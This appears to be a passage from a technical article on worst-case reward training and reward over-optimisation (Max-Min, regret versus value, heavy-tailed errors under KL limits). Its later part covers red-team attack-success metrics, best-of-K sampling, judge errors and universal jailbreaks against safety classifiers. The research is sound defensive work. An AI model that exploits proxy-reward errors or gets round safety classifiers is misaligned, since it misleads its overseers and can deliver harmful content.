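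### What the correlated-proxy experiments found

Liu and colleagues tested their Max-Min method on four simulated control tasks and one language-model task. In the traffic task, the proxy rewards speed, while the true reward concerns commuting time. In the pandemic task, the proxy omits political costs. In the glucose task, the proxy measures expected cost instead of patients' health, and in the tomato task, it adds a bonus for standing at a sprinkler. In the language-model task, a reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy for one with 8 billion.

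| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, Max-Min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Max-Min always has the better worst case, but it earns less true reward on three of the five tasks, including the language model task. The worst-case figures exclude episodes with situations the reference policy never visited.

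Every worst-case figure in the table is negative, but keeping the reference policy would have scored 0, so the training evidently falls short of the optimum for its own objective. Another comparison on the traffic task confirms this. When evaluated at ρ = 0.9, a policy trained for ρ = 0.9 had a worst case of about −9,330, while one trained for ρ = 0.3 had a worst case of −22. Liu and colleagues suggest using a moderate ρ when the true correlation is unknown. That may be good practical advice, but some of the benefit probably comes from easier optimisation.

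Their second version ties the reward's values together by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, with no negative weights, so the adversary chooses only the weights. This policy's true reward was 16.46 on the traffic task and 3.65 on the pandemic task, well above the unrestricted version on both. Its worst-case reward was also positive when the adversary weighted the proxy's features, at 0.20 and 0.65, but fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the adversary weighted the true reward's features, some of which the policy had not trained on. Tying the values together thus made the policy much less over-conservative, but an adversary could still exploit it through the features the developer had omitted.

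### When one global choice equals many separate ones

With a single prompt, picking a reward function is the same as picking a vector of scores, so the levels differ only when there are at least two prompts. Suppose that models A and B score two responses to each of two equally common prompts.

| | Bold response (A, B) | Cautious response (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Prompt 2 | 1, 5 | 2, 2 |

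If the adversary must use the same model for both prompts, bold responses guarantee an average of 3. If it can use model B on prompt 1 and model A on prompt 2, bold responses guarantee only 1, and the best possible guarantee is 2.

A global adversary can be equivalent to a per-prompt one. Wang and colleagues prove that the global problem splits into one problem per prompt when the uncertainty set contains every combination of the reward vectors allowed for separate prompts and the policy's answers to each prompt are unrestricted. They state the result for regret, the gap between a policy's value and that of the best policy under the same reward, but the argument also works for value itself. The objective is an average over prompts, and each term depends only on the policy's answers to that prompt and the rewards for them. Choices on one prompt don't restrict choices on another, so the worst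 reward function combines the worst vector for each prompt, and the best policy combines the best answers to each.

This is rectangularity again, with prompts in place of states. It also applies to POWER, although POWER's adversary nominally picks a single reward function. The misfit M(r) is a sum over comparisons, and POWER penalizes it with a fixed weight instead of limiting the total. If the class of reward functions contained every possible function, the problem would therefore split into a separate problem for each prompt. Prompts can be linked only through the reward model's structure, such as parameters that affect its scores on every prompt.

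The other half of the result fails when the policy shares parameters across prompts. Suppose that a bold answer guarantees 1 on one prompt and 4 on another, while a cautious answer guarantees 2 on both. A policy that can treat the prompts differently guarantees an average of 3. If training can only make the model bold everywhere or cautious everywhere, the best guaranteed average is 2.5, from being bold. For plain value, the adversary's problem still splits by prompt, but the policy's problem now involves a tradeoff between prompts. Wang and colleagues still solve each prompt separately as an approximation, and treat the solutions as directions for the shared network to follow.

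### A shared error budget and the most exposed prompt

A limit on the reward model's average error over all prompts also breaks the split, because error that the adversary saves on one prompt becomes available on another. Wang and colleagues work out the consequences. Let μ(y|x) be the share of response y among the reward model's training data for prompt x, and call π(y|x)/μ(y|x) the policy's exposure to that response. If the absolute error, weighted by μ and averaged over prompts, is at most ε, then the guaranteed reward is the proxy reward minus

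ε × the highest exposure on any prompt.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common prompts and the policy always gives the same response to each. On 999 of them, that response makes up half of the training data, so the exposure is 2. On the last prompt it makes up 2%, so the exposure is 50. With a pooled error limit of ε = 0.1, the guarantee falls by 5. If the error were limited to 0.1 on each prompt separately, the guarantee would fall by about 0.2. The fall is about 24 times as large under the pooled limit because the adversary can put all of the error on the last prompt.

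To do so, however, the adversary has to assume that the reward model is wrong by 5,000 on that prompt. If rewards can only lie between 0 and 10, the guarantee can fall by at most about 0.21. A limit on the root-mean-square error also discourages concentrating the error on one prompt, because it squares each error. At the same value of 0.1, and with no limit on the range of rewards, the guarantee would fall by about 0.14. The correlation constraint of Liu and colleagues also uses squares, so it is less sensitive to a single prompt than the absolute-error limit. A developer who adopts a pooled budget should therefore state the largest credible error on any one answer. If one answer could be catastrophic, that error may be large, and focusing on the most exposed prompt is then appropriate.

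### Are reward errors shared across prompts?

The right level depends on how the reward model's errors on different prompts are related. If the model overrates long answers everywhere, its errors share a cause, and a per-prompt worst case is too conservative because it allows length to be good on one prompt and bad on the next, which cannot happen. If the errors are unrelated, a per-prompt worst case is also too conservative, because the errors will not all reach their limits together.

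Unrelated errors do not cancel, though, because training steers the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose every prompt has ten equally good answers, and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the policy always gives the top-scoring answer, its proxy reward will be too high by about 1.54 on average, however many prompts there are. A moderate discount for each uncertain response suits this problem. Using a separate worst case for every prompt makes sense in a third situation, where people look for answers to each prompt that the reward model misjudges.

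A developer could measure how reward errors correlate across prompts by training many reward models on fresh samples of comparisons. Each model would score the same two policies' answers to the same 100 prompts. For each prompt, the developer would record how far each model's estimate of the difference between the policies is from the average estimate across all the models. Using differences removes any offset that a model adds to every answer. If these deviations have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated across prompts, the models' averages over the 100 prompts will vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. A correlation of only 0.1 between prompts would raise that to 0.33. Faults common to all the models would not show up in this variation, so the developer would also need trusted human judgements to check the overall average.

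The existing evidence is less direct, but it suggests that a substantial part of reward error is shared across prompts. Hahami and colleagues cite studies in which trained policies became more verbose or more flattering, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that human raters give too much credit to assertive answers. These faults can recur on almost any prompt. Hahami and colleagues also cite Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that ensemble members can share failures, and that the minimum can do worse than the mean when an ensemble is small or its members are too alike. Errors shared by ensemble members are not necessarily shared across prompts, but errors that survive retraining probably have a common source in the data or the underlying model. PEPO's separate training sets cannot remove a bias that all the annotators share.

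Ordinary accuracy figures do not help with this choice because they do not show how errors are distributed. The main proxy in Wang and colleagues' experiments agreed with a stronger reward model on 85.7% of 5,000 pairs of answers, but the disagreements could be scattered at random or concentrated on long answers.

A developer can also use two levels at once, for example by combining a variance discount for each response with a single unknown penalty c, between 0 and some maximum, for each word beyond the reference model's average length. An adversary that chooses c once will set it to the maximum if the policy's answers exceed that length on average and to zero otherwise, so a short answer elsewhere can offset a long answer to a hard question. If the adversary chose c again for each response, every long answer would be penalized and short answers would earn no credit.

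## Whether worst-case reward training gives up too much

At every adversary level, pessimism about rewards steers a policy away from some good answers. Whether that loss is justified depends on how badly the policy would have done without pessimism.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured reward over-optimisation in 2023, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They optimised answers against a smaller proxy reward model in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and keeps the one that scores highest. In both cases, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recounts, the gold reward rose at first and then fell. The proxy reward kept rising, so the training signal did not show when over-optimisation began.

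Caution can help by preventing true quality from declining after its peak or by raising the peak. A developer who can check true quality during training can already stop at the peak, so they benefit only if caution raises it.

### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues compared two robust objectives with six other methods. Worst-case value maximizes reward under the worst plausible reward function. Worst-case regret minimizes the gap in reward between the policy and the best policy under the same reward function. Both use the per-prompt adversary described in the previous section, with a limit on the total error across the responses to a prompt.

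The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters. The proxy was a reward model with about 184 million parameters, and a larger reward model served as the gold judge. Each run made 300 updates, with 16 sampled answers per prompt and no KL penalty. The table gives each method's highest gain in gold reward over the initial policy, averaged over five random seeds. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is an older reinforcement learning method that trains a second network to predict rewards.

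| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL from the initial policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, best version | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Worst-case regret, simple version | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| BSPO (penalises unfamiliar answers) | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42.2 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
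| InfoRM (penalises unusual internal features) | 0.87 | 2.90 | 44.7 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

Training on worst-case value came last, well below training with no protection. Its adversary operated at the same level and had the same information about the budget as the regret adversary, so the level alone cannot explain the result.

The gap between 1.43 and 0.79 is larger than the effect of regret alone. The best version also had a budget that grew as the policy moved away from its starting point, and it spread its correction over several answers, whereas worst-case value had a fixed budget. Wang and colleagues chose the best version's settings from a grid of 20 combinations, tuning against the stronger reward model. The simple version is a closer match for worst-case value. It scores 0.38 higher than worst-case value, still a large difference, but lower than both PPO and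 GRPO. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence for regret over value than for regret over ordinary training.

The fixed budget may also have been too large for worst-case value. In training, the simple regret method adds a bonus to one sampled answer, chosen for its high proxy score and low probability. The matching correction for worst-case value subtracts a penalty from the most likely answer. The standard budget was 40, while proxy rewards usually differ by only a few points. GRPO then rescales the 16 scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the code follows the published formulas, the penalised answer ends up near −3.9 and the other 15 near +0.3, almost regardless of the proxy. Such an update would mainly teach the model to avoid its most likely answer.

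The five ensemble members were small text encoders, weaker than the main proxy, so their low scores provide little evidence about pessimism. Comparing the two ensemble rows is fairer because they use the same members, and the variance penalty raised the peak from 0.94 to 1.00. Wang and colleagues also implemented the minimum over the members but left it out of the main comparison.

These results come from one small policy and a judge that is itself a reward model. The proxy was trained on 20,000 pairs labelled by that judge, so its errors are those of a small model imitating a larger one and may not resemble the errors of a model trained on human choices. No method used a KL penalty, so the benchmark does not show whether worst-case regret would improve on RLHF, which usually includes one.

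### How value and regret hedge differently

Suppose the proxy gives three responses scores of 3, 2 and 0, and the adversary may change the scores by a total of 2. The table compares three policies.

| Probabilities of the three responses | Proxy value | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

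A value adversary does the most damage by lowering the reward of the most likely response, so the best defence is to make the top two responses equally likely. A regret adversary can do the most damage by raising the reward of a response that the policy gives too rarely. If the policy splits evenly between the top two, the adversary raises the first response's reward from 3 to 5. The policy then earns 3.5 when it could have earned 5, a regret of 1.5. For the policy in the middle row, raising the reward of either of the top two responses by 2 produces a regret of 0.75, and every other policy has a higher worst-case regret.

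Wang and colleagues derive the regret policy from a three-step rule they call water-filling. In this rule, r̂ᵢ is the proxy score of response i, r̂₁ is the highest score and δ is the budget.

1. Lower a threshold t from the top score for as long as two totals stay within δ. One is the sum of (r̂ᵢ − t) over all responses that score above t. The other is the sum of (r̂₁ − r̂ᵢ) over the same responses.
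2. Give each response above the threshold, except the best, a probability of (r̂ᵢ − t)/δ.
3. Give the remaining probability to the best response.

In the example, the threshold is 1.5, where the excesses of 1.5 and 0.5 use up the budget. The first response gets 1.5/2 = 0.75 and the second gets 0.5/2 = 0.25. The second total keeps the policy from hedging with responses that give up too much proxy reward. The next table shows the results of both objectives for the same scores at other budgets.

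| Budget | Policy for worst-case value | Policy for worst-case regret | Proxy values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 3 and 3 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 2.5 and 2.75 |
| 4 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 2.5 and 2.63 |
| 8 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.5, 0.375, 0.125 | 1.67 and 2.25 |
| 20 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 | 1.67 and 1.9 |

The value policy mixes responses regardless of how they score relative to each other, while the regret policy always favours the better-scoring ones. Overestimating the budget therefore does more harm under worst-case value than under worst-case regret. At a budget of 8, the value policy already picks responses at random.

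Reward errors that affect competing policies equally also do not change regret. As in the previous section, a policy's exposure to a response is how often the policy gives it relative to the reward model's training data. Worst-case value penalizes exposure itself, while worst-case regret penalizes differences in exposure between the policy and its plausible rivals. If every serious candidate gives the same rare response to some prompt, an error in that response's score cannot change which candidate is best. Wang and colleagues use this distinction to bound the regret of each method. The bound for worst-case regret can be tighter but is not always, because a plausible rival that concentrates on a very rare response can differ in exposure from the best policy by more than the best policy's own highest exposure.

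The same idea works with an adversary that chooses one reward function for everything. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to imitation learning, where a system infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. Many reward functions fit a few demonstrations, so they keep every function under which the best policy would beat the expert by no more than a set margin, and search among these for the one with the largest regret. A second policy, trained on the chosen function, stands in for the best policy. The method did better than standard imitation learning on complex tasks with few demonstrations. Regret can therefore be used at coarse levels as well as fine ones, and a developer can choose the level and the measure of failure separately.

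### When the ranking is right, and when it is wrong

Wang and colleagues prove that if the true reward is an increasing function of the proxy reward, the regret policy's expected true reward is at least as high as the value policy's. The proxy's scores can therefore be wrong, as long as it ranks the responses correctly. They prove this by showing that, for every j, the regret policy gives the top j responses at least as much total probability as the value policy does. In the example, the regret policy gives the top response 75% probability, compared with 50% under the value policy.

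The theorem compares the two robust policies only with each other. When the ranking is correct, the best policy is to give the top response every time, and any hedging does worse. The theorem therefore shows that regret training gives up less than worst-case reward training, but not that a developer should give up anything.

Regret can do worse when the proxy ranks answers wrongly, a case the theorem does not cover. If the true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, the even split earns 1.5 and the regret policy earns 1.25. These true rewards differ from the proxy scores by a total of 2, exactly the budget, so the adversary was supposed to cover this case. The only evidence on poor rankings comes from additional runs with a proxy that agreed with the gold model on 73.6% of pairs, against 85.7% in the main benchmark. Over-optimization was more severe in these runs, and Wang and colleagues see more room for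 regret to help. With a proxy that agreed on 95.2% of pairs, the methods performed similarly. The pattern is plausible, but agreement on ordinary pairs does not measure how well a proxy ranks the unusual answers that training pushes the policy toward.

A more serious objection to regret is that it treats a missed benefit like a harm of the same size. Suppose a cautious answer is worth 0, and a bold answer is worth 10 under one plausible reward function and −1,000 under another. A policy that maximizes worst-case value never gives the bold answer. If a policy gives it with probability p, its regret is 10(1 − p) under the first function and 1,000p under the second. The larger of the two is smallest at p = 10/1,010, or about 1%, which means about 100,000 bold answers over ten million uses. Maximizing worst-case value looks too cautious when every answer is a matter of taste, as in the benchmark,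 but developers want that caution when one bad answer could be catastrophic and a safe alternative exists.

### Pessimism in best-of-N sampling

Pessimism can also raise peak performance. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested a penalty on each response separately. They trained a small network, using only typical responses, to predict the reward model's internal features. Its predictions are accurate for familiar kinds of response and poor for strange ones, so the squared prediction error serves as a measure of uncertainty. The method subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and keeps the response with the highest result.

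Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated N answers to each problem, with N up to 512. The penalty network was trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder problems, and BIG-Bench Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
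| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On all three sets, the penalty both raised the peak and reduced the decline, which is good evidence that pessimism need not reduce performance. However, ignoring the reward model's score altogether (the last row) worked best on the two harder sets, so a bad proxy may be worse than none in those cases.

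Some of the gain probably comes from formatting, because the problems asked for the final answer in a set form and typical answers followed it. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong and badly formatted solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that on easier problems the penalty helps by removing correct solutions in the wrong format. In open conversation, an unusual answer is less likely to be faulty.

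A further test kept the per-response penalty but had the network predict a random network's features instead of the reward model's. With a penalty weight of 0.8, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 78.1% with random features and 82.1% with the reward model's, compared with 78.9% with no penalty. At N = 512, accuracy was 74.9%, 81.0% and 71.2%, respectively. Both penalties used the same adversary level, so the difference between them came from how well each identified the answers that the reward model scores incorrectly. This may also help explain why worst-case value did poorly in the benchmark, since its budget treats every score as equally likely to be wrong.

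Yu and colleagues attribute an earlier method's caution to the level at which its adversary acts. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), which Block co-wrote, proposes InferenceTimePessimism, a sampling rule that limits the chi-squared divergence between the selected answers and the model's usual ones. It guarantees good results when the reward model's average squared error is small. Yu and colleagues argue that such a limit penalises all unusual answers alike, including those that the reward model judges correctly. They report that the earlier method's performance does not decline as N grows, but that it rarely beats ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N. This is suggestive, but a direct comparison would require running both methods on the same models and problems.

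Pessimism has also helped in training. PEPO, the ensemble method from the previous section that scores each response by its lowest implied reward, outperformed DPO on three models with seven or eight billion parameters, and Barla and colleagues found that it also did so on a model with 34 billion. The exact form of PEPO needs more computation when the ensemble members disagree more. One member drafts an answer, and the method accepts it with a probability that depends on how likely the answer is under the other members' distributions. If the members' distributions overlap by only 1%, getting an accepted answer takes about 100 drafts on average. The trade-off was less favourable for the correlated-proxy method, which uses a single reward function for everything. It improved the worst case on all five tasks but achieved less true reward on three.

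### Rare extreme errors under a KL limit

A coarse limit can instead protect too little. The usual KL penalty restricts an average over all the model's answers, so an enormous change in a few of them may barely affect it. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this can make the protection worthless.

The result depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. An error X is heavy-tailed if, for every s > 0,

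e^(sx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞,

which means that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. If the proxy reward of the reference model's answers is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target M and any limit ε > 0, some policy has a mean proxy reward above M and a KL divergence below ε. To construct one, pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of all answers scoring above t to c/t, for a constant c. These answers add at least c to the mean. The divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/P(X > t)), which shrinks to zero as t grows, because in a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than t.

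For example, suppose true quality is constant and only the error X varies. In the heavy-tailed case, P(X > t) = 1/t² for t ≥ 1, and in the light-tailed case, P(X > t) = e^(−t). The table gives the KL divergence of a policy that raises the average proxy reward by about 20 using only answers with errors above t.

| Threshold t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 19.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 19.9 |
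| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 20.0 |

In the bottom row of the heavy-tailed case, one answer in 100,000 accounts for the whole gain, and the rest of the policy is unchanged. With the light tail, the same gain requires a divergence of at least about 17.

Limiting each answer separately would prevent this. If no answer could become more than 100 times as likely as before, the answers with errors above 1,000 could raise the average by only about 0.2. But the same cap would stop the model from learning to give a good answer it had almost never given, so a per-answer limit is both harder to exploit and more conservative.

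Heavy-tailed reward errors would also undermine Wang and colleagues' justification for the growing budget in their best method. They rely on an inequality that bounds the average reward error by the KL divergence plus a term containing the average of e^(λ × error) under the reference model. If the error is heavy-tailed, that average is infinite for every λ > 0, so the inequality gives no bound.

Real reward models may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 answers from Llama-7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 at a divergence of 13.35, a very small gain for that much divergence. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible text. The proof shows only that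 bad policies exist, so training may not find them. A bounded reward rules them out. But clipping the reward can cause harm where extreme outcomes matter, as when a trading system stops distinguishing a large loss from a ruinous one.

Light-tailed error does not guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. Gao and co-authors observed the opposite. Kwa and colleagues suggest that in practice the error depends on quality. In a variant of their example, true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy's errors have mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for answers with quality between −1 and 1, and the proxy is exact for all other answers. Nearly all very high scores then come from overrated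 answers in that range, so selecting more strongly for high scores cannot push the average quality much above 1. A developer would have to know which answers the errors affect, and cannot determine that from the KL divergence or the tail of the scores.

A later reply, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which is more sensitive to concentrated changes. It proves that limiting the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 prevents unbounded inflation of the reward when the tails are sub-Weibull, a class that includes some heavy tails but not those that fall like a power of t. At order 2, the Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, averaged over the new policy's answers before taking the logarithm. In the heavy-tailed example, it stays near 4.6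 at all three thresholds, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. A developer can therefore make a pooled limit much harder to exploit by changing the distance measure, without setting a separate limit for every answer.

### An experiment on the adversary level alone

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the adversary level. Wang and colleagues changed the measure of failure, and the random-feature test changed the information a penalty was based on, but both kept the adversary level fixed. The criticism of InferenceTimePessimism concerns two methods that differ in level, divergence and training data.

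A cleaner experiment would train, say, 20 reward models on fresh samples of the same human comparisons and use them as the uncertainty set throughout. One adversary would pick the least favourable model for each response, another for each prompt, and a third once for the whole policy. The starting model, prompts, number of updates and measure of failure would stay the same. For each prompt, the researchers would first subtract each model's average score on the reference policy's answers, since comparisons determine only differences between rewards. Otherwise the per-prompt adversary could pick whichever model gives low scores to everything. They would also have to estimate the global adversary's choice over many batches, because choosing afresh for each batch would make the adversary per-batch rather than global.

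Per-example and per-batch adversaries are stronger than a global one, so they might do worse only because they make training more pessimistic. To separate the effect of strength from that of granularity, the researchers could train on a weighted sum of the average score and the adversary's score, varying the adversary's weight from 0 to 1. At a weight of 0, all three methods are identical. The researchers would then compare the methods across the whole range of weights and at each method's best weight, chosen with one judge and tested with another.

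Adding known errors to the rewards would also help. In one version, every reward model would overrate long answers by an amount that varies between models but is the same on every prompt. In another, the errors would be independent across prompts. The global adversary should do best in the first version, and its advantage should shrink or vanish in the second. If it did not, the usual argument for coarse adversaries would be in doubt. People would have to judge a final set of runs, because reward models may share the faults under study.

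If results varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, five runs per method would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 in gold reward, but detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 17. Repeating the experiment for regret would take more compute, because each of the 20 reward models needs its own approximately best policy for comparison.

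## What a red team should maximise

A red team also has to decide which worst case to look for. Red teams usually report an attack success rate. They list harmful goals, such as getting a model to write a phishing email, attack the model on each one, and calculate the share of goals on which a judge, often another language model, decides that the attack succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers use the name "attack success rate" for several quantities, which differ mainly in how they combine the attempts on each goal.

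### Four objectives and four attackers

Let Y(g, m) be 1 if an attempt at goal g by method m succeeds, and 0 if it fails. Sending the request unchanged counts as a method, m₀. E averages over goals and the randomness in the model's answers.

| Objective | Formula | Matching attacker |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per goal | E[Y(g, m₀)] | A casual user who asks once |
| Best of K attempts per goal | E[max over k of Y(g, mₖ)] | A persistent person with one aim |
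| Best single method | max over m of E[Y(g, m)] | Someone who publishes a method for others |
| Worst goal | max over g and m of P[Y(g, m) = 1] | Someone who will settle for any harmful result |

The persistent person needs only one success and can switch methods to get it. The publisher doesn't know what readers will ask for, so a good published method has to work on many goals. Researchers call such a method "universal" and use "goal-specific" for an attack fitted to one goal.

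Suppose a red team tests three models. Model 1 fails 1% of the time on every goal, whatever the method. Model 2 always fails on a tenth of the goals and never on the rest. Model 3 never complies with a plain request, but each of ten methods always works on a different tenth of the goals.

| | One plain request per goal | Best of 392 attempts per goal | Best single method, one attempt per goal | Worst goal, one attempt |
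|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1% | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Model 2 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Model 3 | 0% | 100% | 10% | 100% |

Model 3 is the safest against casual users, Model 2 against persistent ones and Model 1 against publishers. A developer who ranks models by a single attack success rate has therefore chosen which type of attacker to measure safety against, perhaps without realising it.

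Studies can use the same metric name for different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one large evaluation uses "Top-1" for success by at least one attempt on each goal, while another study uses it for the best single method's average. If a team chooses the best method using the same goals on which it reports the result, some of that method's score is luck, and the team can measure how much only by testing the method on new goals.

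### Too many attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, which reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. The first attack could draw 392 answers for each goal and submit the most promising one to the judge, while the second had only one answer. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent attempts have a 98% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁹²). The reported rates therefore don't show which attack is more effective. A fairer test would give both attacks the same number of attempts.

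Sending the same unchanged prompt many times can score about as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 supposedly harmful prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 published attacks had scored 88% on the same model with about as many attempts, though with a different judge, and most had scored below 60%.

Some of that 83% is harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues concluded that answering would clearly break the relevant usage policy for only one of the ten prompts in the political activities category. Prompts like these distort the worst-goal objective most, because one harmless question that the model rightly answers is enough for a score of 100%.

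The single-attempt rate does not determine the rate after many attempts, which also depends on whether the failures are concentrated on a few goals. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied how the model sampled its answers, the single-attempt rate stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings, but the best-of-49 rate varied widely because some settings gave more goals a small chance of success.

If a model can fail on every goal, the share of goals on which it fails at least once approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. The table compares two models that have the same chance of failing on each goal.

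| Attempts per goal | 1% chance per attempt | 0.1% chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 39% | 4.9% |
| 392 | 98% | 32% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 99.3% |

The second model is ten times as hard to break, but the difference is barely visible in the last row. A better measure for strong attackers is the number of attempts needed to reach a fixed success rate. To reach 95%, an attacker needs 299 attempts against the first model and 2,995 against the second.

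*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) predicts this number from a smaller test. Using 200 attempts per goal on Llama-3.1-8B, it predicted that a 95% success rate would take 466 attempts, and the actual number was 484. The method assumes that the chance of success follows a beta distribution across goals, so the share of unbroken goals eventually falls as a power of the number of attempts, N. If it falls as 1/√N, reducing that share from 20% to 5% takes 16 times as many attempts. But a beta distribution gives every goal some chance of success, so the method cannot identify goals on which the model never fails.

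### When the judge is wrong

Taking the maximum over more attempts also inflates the reported success rate when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of its answers. With one attempt per goal, the reported success rate is 2%. With 50 attempts per goal and independent errors, it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The inflation is smaller if the errors cluster on particular goals. If the judge wrongly flags every answer to one goal in 50 and no others, the rate stays at 2% however many attempts the team makes.

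*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges against 6,642 human labels for answers from four open models. One automated judge had already flagged all of these answers as harmful. On a balanced sample of them, four other judges did only slightly better than chance. Their accuracy on all answers would be higher, because the sample excludes the obvious refusals that most judges get right. But a best-of-K score depends on the flagged answers, so this sample is the relevant one. In one comparison of attacks, a method that relies on heavy sampling had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after a correction for false positives.

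*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), however, reports that false positives often affected repeated sampling less than single attempts, because most of the successful runs contained several harmful answers. Two people checked 400 flagged answers for the paper.

The two papers also correct for judge errors differently. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the success rate by the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful, which overcorrects when a goal has several flagged answers. The earlier paper estimates the chance that at least one flagged answer is truly harmful. Both findings are plausible because judge errors matter more as models become safer. An extra false positive changes nothing on a weak model with many real failures, but false positives may account for most of the score on a model that rarely fails.

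*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers for each goal. If the team in the example requires three out of 50, the false success rate falls from 64% to about 8%. But the rule would also miss most real failures that occur in 2% of attempts, since those goals would reach three flagged answers only about 8% of the time. For severe harms, having people read the flagged answers would be safer. With 100 goals and 50 attempts at each, a 2% error rate would add only about 100 answers to read.

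A panel of judges is a weaker remedy, because the paper found goals on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

Judges can also distort comparisons between models when their overall accuracy is the same for both. If α is the true success rate of single attempts, the expected reported rate is

(true-positive rate) × α + (false-positive rate) × (1 − α).

Suppose α, the share of answers that are actually harmful, is 50% for two models. The judge catches 90% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones. For the second model, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, but the reported attack success rates are 60% and 46%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack.

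### Universal jailbreaks as the target

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Anthropic has tested its Constitutional Classifiers mainly against universal jailbreaks. These classifiers are separate models that monitor a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a universal jailbreak as a method that reliably gets detailed harmful information on the vast majority of queries in a domain. They reason that making a weapon raises many separate questions, and that a non-expert needs help with nearly all of them and cannot check the answers. A method that works on one question in ten would be of little use to that person.

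This argument also supports a stricter count. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a goal only if all k attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k succeed with probability pᵏ. With p = 0.5 and ten attempts, that is about 0.1%, although at least one success is almost certain. One success is enough for an expert who can recognise a good answer, but a novice has to trust every answer and so needs a reliable method.

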